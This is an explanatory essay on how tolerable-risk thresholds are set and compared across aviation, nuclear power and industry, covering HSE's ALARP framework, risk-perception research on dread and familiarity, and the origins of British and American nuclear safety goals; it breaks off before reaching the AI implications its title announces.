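# Why tolerable risk thresholds differ by hazard type and what that means for AI

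## What a tolerable-risk threshold is

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm beyond which an activity may not go ahead unchanged. Regulators set such limits for aircraft, nuclear reactors, chemical works and ships, and AI companies have begun to set related limits, mostly defined by what a system can do. The numbers look very different across industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In Britain, a nuclear or other large industrial plant should expose a member of the public to no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. For comparison, road accidents killed about one person in 16,800 in the UK in 1999.

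Differences in units account for most of the apparent hundred-thousand-fold gap between the risk Britain lets a power station impose on its neighbours and the risk America lets a mechanical failure impose on air passengers. The British legal limit would also allow a reactor to pose a greater risk than the roads, but actual reactors are much safer than that. British regulators put the risk to people living near one at around one in a million a year, about a sixtieth of the risk on the roads in 1999. Real differences between the limits remain after the units are converted. A stricter limit may reflect a real difference between two hazards, a value that people hold, or a mistake, and it takes some care to tell which.

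### Risk, and who bears it

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety in Britain, distinguishes a hazard from a risk. A hazard is anything with the potential to do harm, such as a tank of flammable gas. The risk is the chance that it will harm someone in a specified way. A one in a thousand chance of a burn is very different from a one in a thousand chance of an explosion that levels a street, so HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) treats every risk as having at least two parts, a probability and an event.

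Statistical risk is the chance of harm as estimated from accident records, models or expert judgement. Counting is enough to estimate it for house fires or road deaths, but not for rare events. To estimate the chance of an air crash in Britain killing 500 people, HSE had to scale down worldwide experience. Perceived risk is how risky people judge a hazard to be, whatever its statistical risk. *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (Cole and Withey, 1981) reviewed early experiments in which a small group of experts gave risk ratings that tracked annual deaths closely, while lay people's ratings tracked them only modestly. Lay people were also responding to other things, above all dread.

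Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a particular exposed person. Societal risk is the chance of accidents that kill many people at once. Many regulators set a separate limit for each, because one can be high while the other is low. A chemical store beside a single cottage may put its occupant in serious danger but be unable to kill more than a handful of people. A gas pipeline under a city adds almost nothing to any one resident's chance of dying this year, but it could kill hundreds in a single accident.

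### Three bands and two lines

In HSE's usage, tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of a benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further where they can. This differs from accepting a risk, which means being content to leave it as it is.

Two lines divide the scale of individual risk into three bands. A risk above the upper line is unacceptable however large the activity's benefits, and the activity must stop or change unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. HSE draws this line at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. It based these figures largely on risks that people already ran at work and on the road. A risk below the lower line, which is 1 in a million per year for both groups, is broadly acceptable, and regulators normally ask for no further reduction. Between the two lines is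 the tolerable band, where the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

To see how ALARP works, suppose a plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000 each, and a new valve would halve it. The valve would prevent 0.025 deaths a year on average, or one every forty years. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, which makes the valve worth £25,000 a year. An operator who could fit it for £20,000 a year would have to do so. At £30,000 the operator would probably still have to, because an operator can decline only if the cost grossly exceeds the benefit. HSE sets no general ratio for "grossly", so how far the cost must exceed the benefit has to be argued from the circumstances.

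*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, justifies a ceiling on risk by setting out the weaknesses of three simpler rules. A rule that only weighs costs against benefits puts no upper limit on the risk to any one person, so it could leave a few people in extreme danger as long as everyone else gained enough. A rule that only guarantees each person a certain level of protection tends to push regulators towards worst-case assumptions and very expensive remedies. A rule that always demands the best available technology would require furniture makers to install the clean rooms used in drug factories. HSE applies the guarantee at the top of the risk scale and weighs costs against benefits lower down, with technical good practice as a supplement throughout.

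In practice the ceiling decides few cases. British construction workers died at a rate of about 1 in 17,000 a year in the late 1990s, far below the 1 in 1,000 that HSE treats as the limit for workers. Most decisions depend instead on whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and on considerations that death rates don't measure. Domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in the same period, which puts it in the broadly acceptable band. HSE still pursued landlords who skipped safety checks, because they were saving money by putting their tenants, who were often young, at risk.

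The scheme remains in use, though parts of it are under review. HSE said in June 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind the bands. For nuclear power, the government told the UK Parliament in March 2026 that an independent panel would review how regulators and industry interpret the framework. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the American nuclear regulator had proposed dropping its counterpart to ALARP.

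### Why the numbers cannot be compared as they stand

Limits set per flight hour, per plant and per person use different units. Ranking them requires an estimate of how many hours a person flies or how many people live near the plant. The obvious shared measure is a person's yearly chance of dying from the hazard.

If an aircraft has exactly a one in a billion chance per flight hour of a failure that kills everyone aboard, someone who flies on it for 20 hours a year faces a yearly risk of 1 in 50 million. A pilot who flies it for 800 hours a year faces a risk of 1 in 1.25 million. These figures somewhat understate the risk of flying, because the one in a billion limit applies to each kind of failure separately and leaves out crashes with other causes.

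Under its limit on societal risk, HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. At that frequency, the risk to each resident depends on how many others share the danger. If 10,000 people live within reach, all equally exposed, and the accident kills exactly 50 of them, each has a yearly risk of 1 in a million. If only 200 people live within reach, the risk is 1 in 20,000. Anyone who lives so close that every such accident would kill them faces the full 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit for an individual, so a site can meet the societal limit and still exceed the individual one.

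| Figure as stated | Exposure assumed | One person's yearly chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft failure: 1 in a billion per flight hour | 20 hours a year, no survivors | 1 in 50 million |
| The same | 800 hours a year, no survivors | 1 in 1.25 million |
| Industrial site: 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident killing 50 | 10,000 residents, equally exposed | 1 in 1 million |
| The same | 200 residents, equally exposed | 1 in 20,000 |
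| UK limit for a member of the public near a large plant | Already per person | 1 in 10,000 |
| UK road deaths in 1999 | Average over the whole population | 1 in 16,800 |

Converting the hourly aviation limit to an annual risk narrows its apparent gap with the British public limit from a factor of 100,000 to 5,000 for the occasional passenger and 125 for the pilot. The pilot's annual figure is close to HSE's estimate of the real risk to people living near a nuclear plant. If the average person spends an hour a day on the road, the 1999 road death rate converts to about 1 in 6 million per hour, some 160 times the aviation limit.

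Koessler and colleagues give the British limit as 1 in 10,000 "per plant-year", which is easy to misread as the chance that the plant kills anybody at all. HSE means the yearly chance that one particular person dies because of one plant. If 10,000 people lived beside a plant and each bore the full 1 in 10,000 risk, the plant would kill one of them a year on average and still be exactly at the limit. A reader who misread the limit would expect one death in 10,000 years.

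Leisure risks show how much exposure matters. HSE estimated the risk of death from rock climbing at 1 in 320,000 per climb. For the average climber, who HSE estimated makes 20 climbs a year, the annual risk is 1 in 16,000, about the same as the average person's risk of dying on the roads. Someone who climbs solo for five hours every weekend has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a year.

The number of years of life lost per death differs between hazards. By HSE's figures, a fatal accident typically shortens the victim's life by about 35 years, and a fatal cancer caused by radiation by about 15, because the cancer usually develops in old age. If deaths are weighted by years of life lost, a radiation death should count for roughly 0.43 of an accidental one. Most published limits don't include this adjustment, which makes radiation look worse than it is compared with a fall or a collision.

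### How regulators arrive at a level

Koessler and colleagues find that regulators have mainly used three methods. One is revealed preference, which infers what risk people accept from what they already do or live with. HSE looked at the risks of driving, and the American nuclear regulator looked at those of coal, a competing source of electricity. But people may put up with a risk because they cannot practically avoid it. Cole and Withey made this point about surveys that ask what people would pay for cars or electricity in a society where hardly anyone can do without either. The objection seems at least as damaging to the inference from driving, because a commuter with no bus route may drive without finding the road death rate acceptable.

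Most regulators appear to have simply copied their limits from another industry or country. This is probably why rules for nuclear plants, ships and factories so often limit individual risk to one in a million a year. Copying makes limits more consistent, but it also separates them from the benefits and costs that may have justified the original number.

Few regulators have tried cost-benefit analysis from scratch, and shipping is the main exception. Maritime regulators set how much benefit to society should outweigh one death. But they took the ratio from aviation, which has a good safety record and plentiful statistics, and used company revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue is a poor measure when much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Koessler and colleagues expect this to be a problem for AI, whose benefits may include basic scientific advances.

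A fourth method, expressed preference, uses surveys or experiments to find out what risk people accept. Cole and Withey doubted that it would yield a threshold. They argued that people rarely decide about a risk on its own. People decide about a power station or a road, including its benefits and less tangible qualities, and in 1981 nobody knew how much the risk weighed in that decision. Researchers have since surveyed people about the risks they would accept from self-driving cars and AI. The answers deserve attention, but they reflect how people imagine the whole activity, not just its risk.

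### Four reasons why limits might differ

When two limits still differ after conversion to the same units, the simplest explanation is a difference in benefits. People tolerate more risk from an activity that benefits them more. HSE's limit for workers is ten times higher than its limit for the public, at least partly because workers are paid. If this is right, limits should loosen as benefits grow, and should be loosest for the people who receive those benefits.

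Two limits for the same hazard can differ because the cost of reducing the risk differs. When HSE revised its nuclear document in 1992, it kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for any large plant and adopted a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. A public inquiry had called for the stricter figure, and HSE agreed because a new station could broadly achieve it. Where cost explains the difference, new designs should face stricter limits than old ones, and limits should tighten as safety gets cheaper.

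Thresholds also differ because of the character of the hazard, including whether it kills many people at once, whether those exposed chose it, whether they understand it, and whether it threatens children or later generations. In 1993 four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. The government then licensed commercial providers of such activities, although the record showed a low risk of death and licensing is normally reserved for hazards such as explosives and nuclear sites. The three-way question is hardest to answer here. Some of what people fear in a hazard is real harm that a death count misses, such as land that nobody can use for decades after a reactor accident. A special duty of care towards children looks more like a value. Some of the fear may also come from mistaken beliefs about how often accidents happen. Isolating the effect of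 a hazard's character requires comparing hazards that have similar benefits and similar costs of control but face different limits.

Historical accident is one possible explanation for the differences, and there is some evidence for it. Rapeli (2023), in *Comparison of societal risk acceptance criteria in different areas of society*, compared limits across transport, the process industries and nuclear power, and found that their level depended more on which country or body had set them than on the industry they governed. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly frequency that regulators accept ranges from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The difference in benefits would have to be very large to justify a factor of 100,000. But a national pattern doesn't prove that the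 differences are accidental, since one country may care more than another about disasters, or be able to spend more on preventing them. A British taskforce on nuclear regulation has concluded that the government should define what counts as tolerable for the whole country instead of leaving it to each regulator, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

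## The experiments on dread, control and novelty

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records to estimate how much danger society accepts in return for a given benefit. This revealed-preference method is based on the assumption that a society finds an acceptable balance between danger and benefit by trial and error.

Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure, which let him put skiing, flying and mains electricity on one graph. He also estimated what each activity was worth in dollars to the average person, and separated the risks people choose from those they don't. For the same benefit, the public appeared to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Accepted risk appeared to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk from an activity worth twice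 as much.

If people really accepted a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, that would account for many of the differences between official limits, but the figure depends on very little data. Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted Starr's points in *Revealed Preferences* and found that his involuntary curve had only four: motor vehicles (which many drivers would consider a voluntary risk), commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had placed the natural hazards point arbitrarily, because he had assigned those hazards no benefit. Without that point, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of benefit for involuntary activities, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary ones. Curves with such different slopes cross, so no single ratio describes the gap between them at every level of benefit.

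The benefit figures were just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen used the utilities' output instead and got about $100 at most. Under Starr's cubic rule, that tenfold difference in benefit changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold, which is as large as the whole gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control played an important part in what people accept, and doubted only that accident statistics could be used to measure it.

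### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, with two colleagues, put Starr's question to 76 people in a questionnaire. They recruited them through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group whose members they described as generally liberal and environmentally minded. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study and describe its method in full in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

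The researchers listed 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. One group of participants ranked them by the risk of dying, gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky. Another group ranked and scored the benefits in the same way, and was told to ignore the risks.

Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable. The instructions defined an acceptable level as "good enough", meaning that more safety would not be worth the cost or the restrictions. Participants could answer that an activity was acceptable as it stood, could be riskier, or was too risky, and in the last two cases they said by how many times. Dividing the perceived risk by this factor gives the acceptable risk. If people score a hazard at 50 and want it five times safer, its acceptable risk is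 10.

In 1978, participants judged the activity too risky in half of their answers and said it could be riskier in only a tenth. This counts against Starr's method, which assumes that current risks are roughly the ones people want. The results fit his view of benefits better, since acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, but the correlations were only 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

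*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the American nuclear regulator, concluded that no all-purpose number can express the risk a society accepts, because what is acceptable depends on the alternatives, and the survey had offered none. It also warned that the wording of unfamiliar questions can strongly influence the values people express.

### Nine qualities and two dimensions

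The last part of the questionnaire had the most influence. Participants rated all 30 hazards on nine seven-point scales. Five covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether those exposed understand it, whether scientists understand it, whether skill or care can prevent harm, and whether the risk is new. The other four covered whether death comes at once or later, whether the risk kills people one at a time or many at once, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and whether people can think about the risk calmly or feel dread "on the level of a gut reaction".

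Many of these ratings were correlated. For instance, hazards that people thought of as voluntary also tended to seem controllable and well understood. Factor analysis summarises such overlaps. For example, a school might have marks for every pupil in nine subjects. If pupils who do well in algebra usually do well in physics, and pupils who do well in French usually do well in German, two scores per pupil may hold most of the information in the nine marks. The calculation finds the groupings and gives each subject a "loading" on each score, which measures how strongly it is related to that score. The researcher chooses names for the scores, and the calculation does not prove that they correspond to anything in the pupils' heads.

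In the 1978 data, two dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation in the average ratings. One combined how new, poorly understood, delayed, involuntary and uncontrollable a hazard was. The other was mainly how likely a mishap was to kill. The researchers first named them "technological risk" and "severity", and later "unknown risk" and "dread risk".

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, describe a larger map of hazards, based on ratings of 18 qualities. People rated nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology as both dreaded and unknown. They dreaded nerve gas, large dams and commercial aviation too, but thought they understood them. Microwave ovens and water chlorination seemed unfamiliar but not frightening, while cars, bicycles and power mowers seemed neither. In these surveys, dread predicted perceived risk better than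 unfamiliarity did. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they wanted.

### Where experts and the public parted

The same team put the 30 hazards to students, to members of a business and professional club and to a group of experts. Slovic and colleagues give the rankings, with 1 as the most risky:

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Business club | Experts |
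|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

Cole and Withey's review noted that the experts were in effect ranking annual deaths. The public was partly wrong about those deaths. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, report that people asked about 41 causes of death overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. The causes they overestimated were mostly dramatic ones, such as homicide and fire, which are easy to recall. But when lay people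 estimated yearly deaths, their figures were closer to the technical ones than their "risk" scores were, so they were counting more than deaths as risk.

For nuclear power, the main additional factor was the potential for disaster. *Rating the Risks*, an article by the same team, reports that almost 40% of people expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if next year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official American study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a year with 100 reactors running. "Prompt" leaves out deaths from later cancers, so the comparison somewhat overstates the public's error. Even so, some of the fear came from a belief about the size of accidents that the technical evidence of the time didn't support.

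X-rays also involve radiation, but people rated them as more voluntary, more familiar and less likely to kill than nuclear power, which was at or near the bad end of every scale. Radiation alone evidently doesn't explain why nuclear power was at the top of the League's list.

### Accidents as signals

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancers. But it led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors around the world and higher construction costs. Slovic and colleagues explain this by treating an accident as information about risk. A crash that everyone understands doesn't change the estimated risk, but an accident in a poorly understood technology suggests that worse may be coming.

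To test this, they asked 21 women to judge ten invented accidents. Some killed many people in familiar ways, such as a bus skidding on ice (27 deaths) or two jumbo jets colliding on a runway (600 deaths). Others killed few people but suggested a hidden fault, such as a reactor accident (one death) or a steering failure in a new car model (three deaths). The more people an accident killed, the more suffering the women attributed to it. Their worry, and the effort they wanted put into investigating the accident and preventing a repeat, increased with how much the accident revealed and were unrelated to the death toll.

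In a second study, 78 students rated how far accidents involving 30 real hazards would serve as warnings, with each accident killing one or two people. The ratings correlated 0.58 with the hazard's position on the dread dimension, 0.71 with its position on the unknown dimension and 0.92 with the two combined.

Both samples were small, and the accidents were imaginary. Still, this part of the research makes the best case for treating some public alarm as reasonable. A reactor accident that kills one person can be evidence that the earlier risk estimate was too low, whereas another crash on an icy road adds little information. Anyone setting a limit for a poorly understood technology therefore has some reason to worry about small failures, even if they barely change the expected number of deaths. Some of the harm from such accidents also comes from the public reaction, and it is less obvious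 that a safety limit should count that harm.

### The replication

Fox-Glassman and Weber kept the 30 hazards, the nine scales and nearly all of the wording. In August 2013 they recruited 83 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid each $3 for about 90 minutes' work. They dropped eight who had clearly not read the instructions. Of the 75 who remained, 33 judged risks and 42 judged benefits.

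The order of the hazards had barely changed. The 1978 and 2013 rankings correlated at 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Two dimensions again summarised the nine scales, capturing 84% of the variation, but the mix of scales in each dimension had shifted. The loadings below run from −1 to 1, and a high positive loading means that hazards with that quality score high on that dimension.

| Quality of the hazard | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
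|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Evokes gut dread | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
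| Likely to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Lack of control belonged almost entirely to the unknown dimension in 1978 and to the dread dimension in 2013. Involuntary exposure also shifted partly from the unknown dimension to dread. The usual description of dread as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary fits the 2013 data and surveys from the 1980s much better than it fits the original 1978 experiment. Neither sample was large enough to compare the two maps formally.

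The findings that failed to replicate matter more for thresholds. In 1978, people wanted the largest reductions in the hazards they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013, these correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.19, too low to distinguish from chance. Participants rated handguns the riskiest hazard but on average wanted almost no reduction in that risk. The link between benefit and acceptable risk also disappeared. The share of answers calling the current risk acceptable rose from 40% to 66%, while the share calling an activity too risky fell from 50% to 26%.

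The question about acceptable levels may have worked badly online. On average, the group that had judged risks wanted both skiing and police work to be about 12 times safer. Two-thirds of all answers were "acceptable", which counts as a factor of 1, so averages that high probably come from a few people entering very large numbers. Fox-Glassman and Weber had found in a pilot that the task was taxing. The ranking of risks looks solid after 35 years, but the measurements of how much safety people want for each hazard do not.

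### How much the averages hide

Almost all of these results come from averages. Researchers take the mean dread score for each hazard, such as nuclear power or bicycles, and look for a pattern across the 30 means. Averaging removes individual differences, so the pattern looks much tidier than any one person's answers. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg became the best-known critic of the method on these grounds.

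Slovic and colleagues checked for this problem in their own data from 95 lay people. Across the 30 hazards, average dread and average perceived risk correlated at 0.68. For each hazard, they then checked whether the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier. The mean correlation was 0.19, so dread accounted for less than 4% of the variation between people in perceived risk. For bicycles, the correlation was 0.07.

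They replied that individual ratings contain a good deal of carelessness, which hides real relationships, and that if everyone dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain why people disagree about it. They also pointed to a survey by Gardner and colleagues of 367 people chosen for their wide range of opinions on nuclear power, including Sierra Club members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Many of the expected relationships did appear in that group. These replies are fair but limited. Comparing averages may be the right way to explain why society treats reactors more strictly than cars, but it gives little help in explaining why one resident fights a power station and the neighbour does not.

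The nine scales are also a limitation because people can respond only to what the researcher has listed. In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed ratings of 84 hazards and found that danger to future generations predicted perceived risk better than any other factor, including expected deaths. But Slovic and colleagues report that when Earle and Lindell let people describe industrial hazards in their own words, nobody spontaneously mentioned future generations. People may have this concern without thinking to mention it, or they may express it only because the questionnaire suggests it.

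Gregory and Mendelsohn could not test blame, outrage or trust in whoever runs a hazard, because the scales did not include them. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected more broadly in 1982 that these studies ignore the social processes that lead a society to fear some risks and disregard others. The rankings give their objection some support. The business club ranked nuclear power eighth and spray cans 23rd, while the League ranked them first and 14th, although both groups had rated the hazards' qualities in much the same way. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy even if it cannot settle every question.

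### What dread measures

The dread dimension may mostly reflect how bad people expect an accident to be, rather than how much they fear it. For *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) gave emotionally worded and neutrally worded questionnaires to 1,838 people from 28 countries. If dread were an emotion, the emotional wording should have raised ratings generally, but it mainly changed ratings of control and choice and did not change estimates of severity. Griffiths concluded that the dimension is chiefly an unemotional measure of consequences, and that feeling is attached separately to control and choice. The emotional wording may not have frightened people much, which weakens the test, but the 1978 figures also support this conclusion. Likelihood of death had a loading of 0.91 on this dimension, compared with 0.60 for gut dread.

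Gregory and Mendelsohn found that hazards expected to kill more people got higher scores for perceived risk but not for dread. If so, a regulator could halve the deaths from a dreaded technology and hardly change how much people dread it. A risk limit based on dread would then reflect how people die, or how many die together, rather than how many die each year.

There is good evidence that feelings also affect risk ratings in another way. In the same reanalysis, hazards that gave people pleasure or economic benefits got lower risk scores, although risk and benefit are separate questions. The likely mechanism is what psychologists call the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from their general good or bad feeling about it. This would explain why some people in one survey saw every highly beneficial activity as low in risk and every risky one as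 low in benefit. It is a problem for anyone setting limits, because weighing benefits against a risk score they have already lowered counts them twice.

It also makes the causal claim doubtful. People who dread a hazard may demand stricter limits because they dread it, or a general dislike of the technology may produce both the dread and the demand. Surveys of existing hazards can't separate these explanations, since hazards such as nuclear power and bicycles differ in many respects. Slovic and colleagues proposed describing invented hazards and varying one quality at a time. Their study of ten imaginary accidents came close to that design, but it varied how informative the accidents were, not how dreadful. None of these studies compared dread with the limits that regulators had set, so at most they show what people say they want.

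### Control and choice

Starr's "voluntary" category conflated choosing to take a risk with controlling it. Airline passengers choose to board but cannot fly the aircraft, and commuters who control their cars may have no choice about driving.

The surveys don't clearly support the idea that control makes a hazard seem less risky. Across the 30 hazards in 1978, the correlation between controllability and perceived risk was −0.04, effectively zero. In 2013 controllable hazards evoked much less dread, but with the other eight qualities held constant, people judged them to be riskier. That second estimate is shaky because the nine qualities overlap and there were only 30 hazards, but people can clearly regard something as both controllable and deadly, as with smoking and handguns.

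Whether control makes people more willing to accept a danger is less settled. The 2013 participants were content with the risk of handguns, smoking and hunting, which they rated as fairly voluntary and controllable, but they wanted motor vehicles, which scored nearly as high on both scales, to be five to eight times safer. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that choice had no effect on dread or perceived risk once they accounted for qualities such as who benefits and whether the harm reaches later generations. They suspected that the apparent effect of choice was really due to fairness or personal benefit. If so, people object more to bearing a risk for somebody else's gain than to lacking a choice, and that objection reflects their values rather than a mistake.

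People are comfortable with risks they control partly because they overrate their own skill. Slovic and colleagues describe bad drivers who speed and tailgate, make trip after trip without a crash, and take this as proof that they drive well. The great majority of people believe they drive better than average. To the extent that people tolerate road deaths because each expects to avoid one, their tolerance is a poor guide for setting limits on other hazards. But control also makes a real difference, because a careful climber can lower her own risk in a way that someone living beside a chemical works cannot. The 1978 scale measured whether people thought skill or diligence could prevent harm, but not whether they overrated their own, so it can't show how much of control's effect on tolerance is justified.

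### Novelty and familiarity

In the 1978 study, people did not see new hazards as riskier than old ones (the correlation between newness and perceived risk was 0.05). In Gregory and Mendelsohn's larger set, newer hazards evoked more dread and somewhat higher perceived risk, but the effect disappeared once they included the other qualities. In the 2013 study, newness on its own went with higher perceived risk, but hazards that scored high on the unknown dimension as a whole had *lower* perceived risk. Food colouring and contraceptives, for example, are comparatively new and poorly understood by those exposed, but few people think of them as deadly.

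Comparing the same hazards over time tests the effect of familiarity better, and the replication allows a rough comparison. Commercial aviation was much less dreaded by 2013, but fatal crashes had also become rarer, so experience of a better safety record may explain the change. Vaccination seemed more dreaded and less well understood than in 1978, despite decades of use. Overall, participants in 2013 were more willing to accept current risks. Fox-Glassman and Weber attribute this to real improvements in safety and to familiarity, but they also allow that the original participants, an environmentally minded group in Oregon, may have set a stricter standard.

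Novelty seems to matter more after an accident. When the students rated how serious a warning a small accident would be, their ratings correlated more closely with the unknown dimension than with the dread dimension. A new technology may therefore cause no special alarm until its first accident, and then cause far more alarm than an old technology would after an accident with the same number of deaths.

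Nuclear power is the clearest case of a hazard that became familiar but still seemed dangerous. In 1978 it was an outlier on both dimensions. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of the 30 hazards on the unknown dimension, but people still rated it riskier than all the others except handguns.

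## Nuclear power: limits tied to everyday risk

Britain applies the same ceiling to reactors and chemical works, a risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. If dread shaped official limits directly, nuclear power should face a stricter limit than any other industry. The American goals for reactors are much stricter than the British ceiling, but the officials who wrote them also started from ordinary risks of death. If dread influenced either country's limits, it did so through the choices behind the headline figures or through the way regulators apply them.

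### How Britain chose its figures

The British limits grew out of a planning dispute. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. He wanted the judgement to be based on public opinion, and thought people had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. According to HSE, many experts had until then thought industrial risk should be left to them, and some said openly that discussing it in public only provoked objections. HSE published a first version of the guidelines in 1988, invited comments, and revised it in 1992 after a second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes, into a new station at Hinkley Point.

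| Yearly risk of death | What it applies to | How HSE justified it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | About the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepts. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceed it. |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public, any large plant | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in traffic at the time |
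| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near new nuclear stations | Barnes had asked for it and a new station could broadly achieve it. Workers in the very safest industries run a similar risk of a fatal accident. |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable level | About the risk of electrocution at home, which doesn't change how people behave |

Only the workers' limit is based directly on risks people already accept. HSE set the public limit by dividing the workers' limit by at least ten, without explaining why it chose ten, and then noted that the result "as it happens" matched the risk on the roads. The limit stayed the same even though the road risk had fallen by 1999. HSE seems to have used the comparison with driving more to reassure people than to derive the limit.

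HSE recognised that people dread some hazards more than others. It remarked that they seemed readier to tolerate 40 deaths a year from electricity in the home than a more insidious hazard such as poisoning. It also said radiation might frighten people because they cannot feel it and because it can cause cancer and harm unborn children. For large accidents, it considered whether people are more averse to death from radiation than from other causes. It weighed this against the fact that most victims of a reactor accident would die of cancer years later, whereas a fire or flood kills at once. The limits for individuals include no numerical adjustment for either consideration.

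The benchmark for new stations is the only figure for risk to the public that applies to nuclear power alone. HSE understood Barnes's figure as the level of risk at which he would find Hinkley Point C acceptable, and declined to extend it to every industrial plant. Dread may have helped to bring the reactor before a public inquiry, but HSE adopted the figure because it was achievable.

In 2001 *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the framework to all the industries HSE regulated. The consultation drew over 150 responses, and none identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulty. This suggests that HSE hadn't set the nuclear limits with dread in mind, since other industries might then have complained that they were too strict. But the evidence is weak, because hardly any industry comes close to the ceiling. The framework also lets regulators respond to public feeling without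 changing the numerical limits. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* notes that society may want regulators to take into account the public reaction to a major disaster, or to a poorly understood threat such as genetically modified organisms.

### From a tenth of one percent to a reactor design

Until 1975 American regulators had no method for calculating the risk of a reactor accident. They made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and required several independent layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to demands for an explicit standard, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent seven years developing. The early proposals were far apart, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Chauncey Starr, by then at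 the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 a year for each person, arguing that people normally accept that much risk in routine living. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed 1 in 100,000.

The NRC's final policy, issued in August 1986, has two numerical objectives. For an average person living close to a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population of the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

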